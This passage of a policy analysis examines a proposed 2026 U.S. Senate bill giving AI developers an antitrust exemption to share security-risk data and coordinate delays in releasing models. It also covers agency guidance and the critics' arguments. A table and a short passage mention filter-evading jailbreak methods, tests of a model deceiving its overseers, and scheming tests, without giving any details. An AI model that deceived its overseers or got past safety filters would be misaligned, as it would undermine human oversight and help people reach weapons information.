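Putting the burden on the companies makes the exemption harder to abuse but less reassuring. In the example of developer E, suppose the exemption cuts the chance of paying damages from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If customers remain as likely to sue, the expected legal cost is still $1.62 million, and E stays out. If the exemption also discourages plaintiffs' lawyers, so that the chance of a lawsuit falls to 3 percent, the cost drops to $570,000 and E joins. The bill would therefore encourage sharing mainly by discouraging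 lawsuits.

#### Applying the bill to risk data

The following answers are predictions from the text:

| Data | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A method of getting nerve agent instructions past a filter | Yes | Could help someone make a chemical weapon |
| 41 accounts that write malware | Probably | The bill doesn't define "offensive cyber weapon", but serious malware should qualify |
| 41 accounts that write fake invoices | No | Ordinary fraud is not a covered risk |
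| Test results showing that a model deceives its overseers | Yes, if the deception substantially weakens control | Loss of oversight |
| Rate of false answers to ordinary questions | No | Poor quality is not a covered risk |
| Dated hacking score for an unreleased model | Probably | Relates to cyber weapons, but the company must show that the date served only security |
| Forecast of a dangerous biological capability | Yes | Helps evaluate or prevent a weapons risk |
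| Cost of repairing a safeguard | No | The bill excludes price and cost information from exchanges |

The proposed exemption would have covered only part of the 2025 OpenAI–Anthropic exercise. The tests for scheming fit the fourth risk, and the jailbreak tests fit where the forbidden questions concerned weapons. The exemption would not have covered the hallucination tests, and it would not cover reports about bad medical advice or chatbots that encourage self-harm. Developers could still share all of this under the rule of reason, as they can now.

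The bill would add the most to the 2015 Act for risk estimates and for test results that don't describe a specific security flaw. It would mostly duplicate the Act for malware accounts and stolen model weights, though it would become more useful if Congress let the Act lapse again.

Developers might have trouble proving that the exemption covers even distillation, the sponsors' main example. A private Chinese company that copies a model might not be "owned, controlled, or directed" by China's government. If developers couldn't prove that it was, or that the copying benefited the Chinese state, they would have to show that the copying created a substantial risk of one of the other dangers, for instance because the copied model would help people build weapons.

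The U.S. Senate bill also has a shorter list of exclusions than the 2015 Act. It rules out price-fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. Unlike the 2015 Act, it doesn't exclude customer lists or information about future competitive planning. Developers could therefore share launch dates and the names of legitimate customers if they could show that a covered security purpose required it. The drafters may have left out these two exclusions because companies can't coordinate a delay without discussing their plans. But developers who only exchange warnings rarely need this information, so Congress could restore both exclusions for them without making those exchanges much less useful.

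### How the bill treats coordinated delay

The bill would change the law most for coordinated delay, which courts might otherwise condemn without considering its benefits. Developers could agree to postpone or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

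The notice requirement makes it important to know when an exchange of facts becomes an agreement on conduct. Suppose developers A, B and C share results on biological risk, file no notice, and all postpone their next models. If a plaintiff proves that they had an understanding to wait, the delay is not exempt, because they gave no notice of it. The developers could file a notice as a precaution, but one that mentioned only "AI risk" would probably not be specific enough.

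The bill's conditions are less strict than those for a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. The companies would not need approval and could begin the delay as soon as they had filed notice. The bill sets no maximum length for the delay and doesn't require the companies to choose the narrowest restriction that would work. The department would have to keep the notice from the public and could use it only to seek an injunction, so customers might never learn why better models were delayed.

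The U.S. Senate bill also doesn't confine a delay to the participants' own models. Its exclusions for price-fixing and boycotts apply only to exchanges of information and assistance. Under this wording, several cloud companies could agree to refuse computing power to a developer they considered dangerous, file a notice, and claim the exemption. They would have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose, which would be hard if they competed with that developer. Still, an exemption that its sponsors call narrow should not make this possible. Limiting the provision to each participant's own models would prevent it.

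The sponsors have said little about this half of the bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, lists key provisions on theft, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but omits agreements to delay models. It also overstates the safeguards by describing the ban on boycotts and market division as if it applied to the whole bill. The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, overstates them too. It says companies must notify the department before any coordinated action, although the bill requires notice only for delays and limits.

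#### The argument for allowing delays

Supporters of the delay provision argue that some precautions fail unless every leading developer takes them. Just Security gives the example of releasing a powerful model first to a small group of trusted customers, so that foreign laboratories can't distill it immediately. If one developer does this while another sells an equally capable model to everyone, the foreign laboratories copy the second developer's model instead. The first developer then loses sales without preventing the copying, and each developer has a reason to open access first.

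The best reply is that the government can solve this problem without letting competitors negotiate with each other. It can set the same release conditions for every developer, or ask each one separately to limit a release. In 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Government conditions leave companies less room to shape the restrictions in their own favor, but they work only if officials understand the danger and act in time.

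### The defense bill and the current status

Before they introduced the bill, its supporters tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes every year. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) in June. It resembles the Senate bill but gives the government more power to intervene:

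| | June amendment | July Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for delays | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordinating a delay or agreeing to one |
| Notice of a delay | To the attorney general and the FTC | To the DOJ's Antitrust Division only |
| Who may seek an injunction | The attorney general or the FTC | The attorney general |
| When the government can stop the conduct | The companies act in bad faith or are "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | The companies fail to prove their purpose, or the attorney general shows that overall AI security risk is likely to rise |

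Under the June text, the government could object that a sincere delay did too much harm to competition. The July text removes that objection. To stop such a delay, the government would have to show that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example because foreign developers with weaker safeguards would take the lead. This change gives companies more certainty, because they would no longer lose the exemption if an official judged their behavior unreasonable, but it also removes a safeguard for customers.

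Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. By mid-September, Gold described the exemption as something they had sought, and it is unclear whether the final law will include any version of it.

The separate bill has made little visible progress. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate on July 23, and Latta and the Democrat George Whitesides led it in the House. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. PolicySoup's *S. 5105* (2026) and *H.R. 9914* (2026) show that each chamber sent its version to its Judiciary Committee, and neither committee appears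 to have acted since. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill has broad support outside Congress. The Office of Senator Jim Banks published endorsements from Google, the Heritage Foundation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and a network through which health organizations share threat information, among others. Almost all the endorsements concern espionage, security threats or sharing information. No endorser explicitly defends an agreement to slow development, so the endorsements are much weaker evidence of support for that provision than for the exchange of warnings.

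### What commenters asked the agencies for

The DOJ and the FTC could remove some of the uncertainty themselves in the guidance they have been considering since February 2026. Commenters in that inquiry broadly agreed that companies need new guidance but disagreed about what it should protect.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute made the broadest request about AI. It wants a safe harbor for both AI security (protecting systems from attack and misuse) and AI safety (whether systems behave as intended). Its examples include hallucinations and "model drift", a gradual change in how a system performs, both of which the bill would usually leave out. The institute also wants the agencies to update their 2014 cybersecurity statement, which deals with technical data such as malicious internet addresses and doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks or corrupted training data. It hopes voluntary cooperation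 will reduce the need for regulation.

Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a former general counsel of the FTC, sees the strongest case for safe harbors in joint research, which can spread risk and combine expertise. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes his list of features that should take a collaboration outside a safe harbor:

- plain agreements on prices, output, wages or the division of customers;
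- restrictions unrelated to the project's legitimate aims;
- rules that exclude others without a technical or investment reason;
- exchanges of competitively sensitive information that the project doesn't need.

These limits would let two developers compare tests for biological risk, but would not protect a general agreement to release fewer models. Abbott's approach would therefore help developers share test results and information about many incidents, but would leave Congress to decide whether they may coordinate delays.

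ITIF asked for general rules, without a special one for AI safety. It wants the agencies to restore the 1996 survey conditions and the safe harbors for research ventures and for collaborations with no more than 20 percent of a market. For information exchange, it would treat the 1996 conditions as a minimum and add tiers that give more freedom to share data that is old, aggregated or anonymous. It would presume an exchange lawful if the information isn't strategic, is old enough and is suitably aggregated.

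This would give companies tests they can apply in advance, but it suits frontier AI poorly. An exchange between all five developers in the hypothetical market would again exceed the 20 percent limit. A warning about a new attack is also meant to be recent and specific, so it would pass only the test that the information not be strategic.

A useful safe harbor for warnings would have to depend on what they contain. The agencies could promise not to challenge exchanges of attack methods and malicious accounts, whatever the participants' market share, as long as the warnings left out prices, costs, legitimate customers and launch plans. That would extend the reasoning of the 2014 statement to dangers such as weapons instructions, which don't always involve an attack on a computer.

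Several others, including the research organization RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, asked for guidance on AI security, according to Just Security. The White House has also endorsed part of the aim. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised to help companies "better coordinate" against distillation.

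### The case against an exemption

#### The fear of protecting incumbents

On September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson called this his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The administration later criticized the companies' efforts in similar terms, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors.

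An exemption alone would do little to protect participating companies from competitors that stay out of the agreement. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company D. If A, B and C stop training for three months while D continues at full speed, A's lead shrinks to about three months. But if new regulations force D to stop as well, or if cloud companies agree to deny it computing power, A keeps its lead and saves money. Ferguson's objection to combining exemptions with regulation is therefore stronger than an objection to an exemption alone.

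The objection has less force against exchanges of warnings, which don't hold any developer back. Smaller companies could use the exemption too, and they have the most to gain from learning about attacks that a larger rival has already seen. A group that excluded them would create a different kind of barrier to competition, so Congress could require fair access as a condition of the exemption.

Law360 describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is only one part of the Senate bill. Official opinion may not be settled. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wants more information about safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. That position leaves room for guidance on exchanging risk data even if the administration keeps opposing a slowdown.

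#### The Chamber panel

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed it, but many of them wanted guidance from the agencies. Only one of the quoted experts would accept either an exemption or guidance, and warned of a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated explicitly without one. The panel's arguments are useful, but it is not a representative survey, and the Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating releases, not about sharing information on incidents or test results.

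One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors. For example, the steel producers packed a meeting to keep out plastic pipe. The bill guards against this mainly by putting the burden of proof on the company, which should find it hard to show an exclusive security purpose if it has a commercial motive. This works less well when the same action serves both safety and profit, as a pause might for a leading developer that proposes one. The developer's employees may sincerely believe in the danger, and a court would struggle to decide how much the profit mattered.

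Another expert thought a standard-setting organization could handle safety under existing law. That is plausible for common tests, but the law that limits damages for such organizations doesn't protect their members. Such an organization is also a slow way to deliver a warning.

A third expert preferred regulation to any exemption, believing that the major developers have already shown that they lack the incentive to keep AI safe. If Congress required every developer to pass the same test before release, developers would not need to agree among themselves on a delay. Such a rule would not entirely replace sharing, though, because developers would still need to learn from one another about newly discovered attacks.

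One opponent of an exemption thought Congress was unlikely to write a coherent rule, and another feared that new technology would make a statute obsolete. The gap in the bill's boycott exclusion supports the concern about coherence. Congress could limit the risk of an outdated rule by making the exemption expire after a few years, as it did with the 2015 Act, but that Act's repeated lapses show that uncertainty about renewal hurts companies.

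#### Whether guidance would be enough

Guidance is quicker to issue and revise than a statute, and the agencies could make it more useful with little effort. One expert asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters, since the current target of 60 to 90 days suits a planned exchange better than a response to a sudden threat. Another panelist favored such letters but doubted that today's agencies would perform well.

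Just Security replies that guidance can't stop customers or states from suing. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity left enough uncertainty that Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. The argument is strong where even a small chance of treble damages prevents a useful exchange. It is less persuasive for technical warnings, because a customer would struggle to show that the warnings harmed competition.

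In guidance, the agencies can explain why a warning about an attack doesn't harm competition, but they can't promise that courts will accept an agreement to delay releases, which withholds better models from customers. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce experts objected that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to excuse harm to competition because of a safety benefit, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it. The expert also feared that if safety were accepted as an excuse, many other social goals would be offered as excuses too. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, partly because short-term politics influences Congress. But if Congress wants to permit agreements to delay releases, it will have to do so by statute, with tighter limits than the Senate bill now contains.
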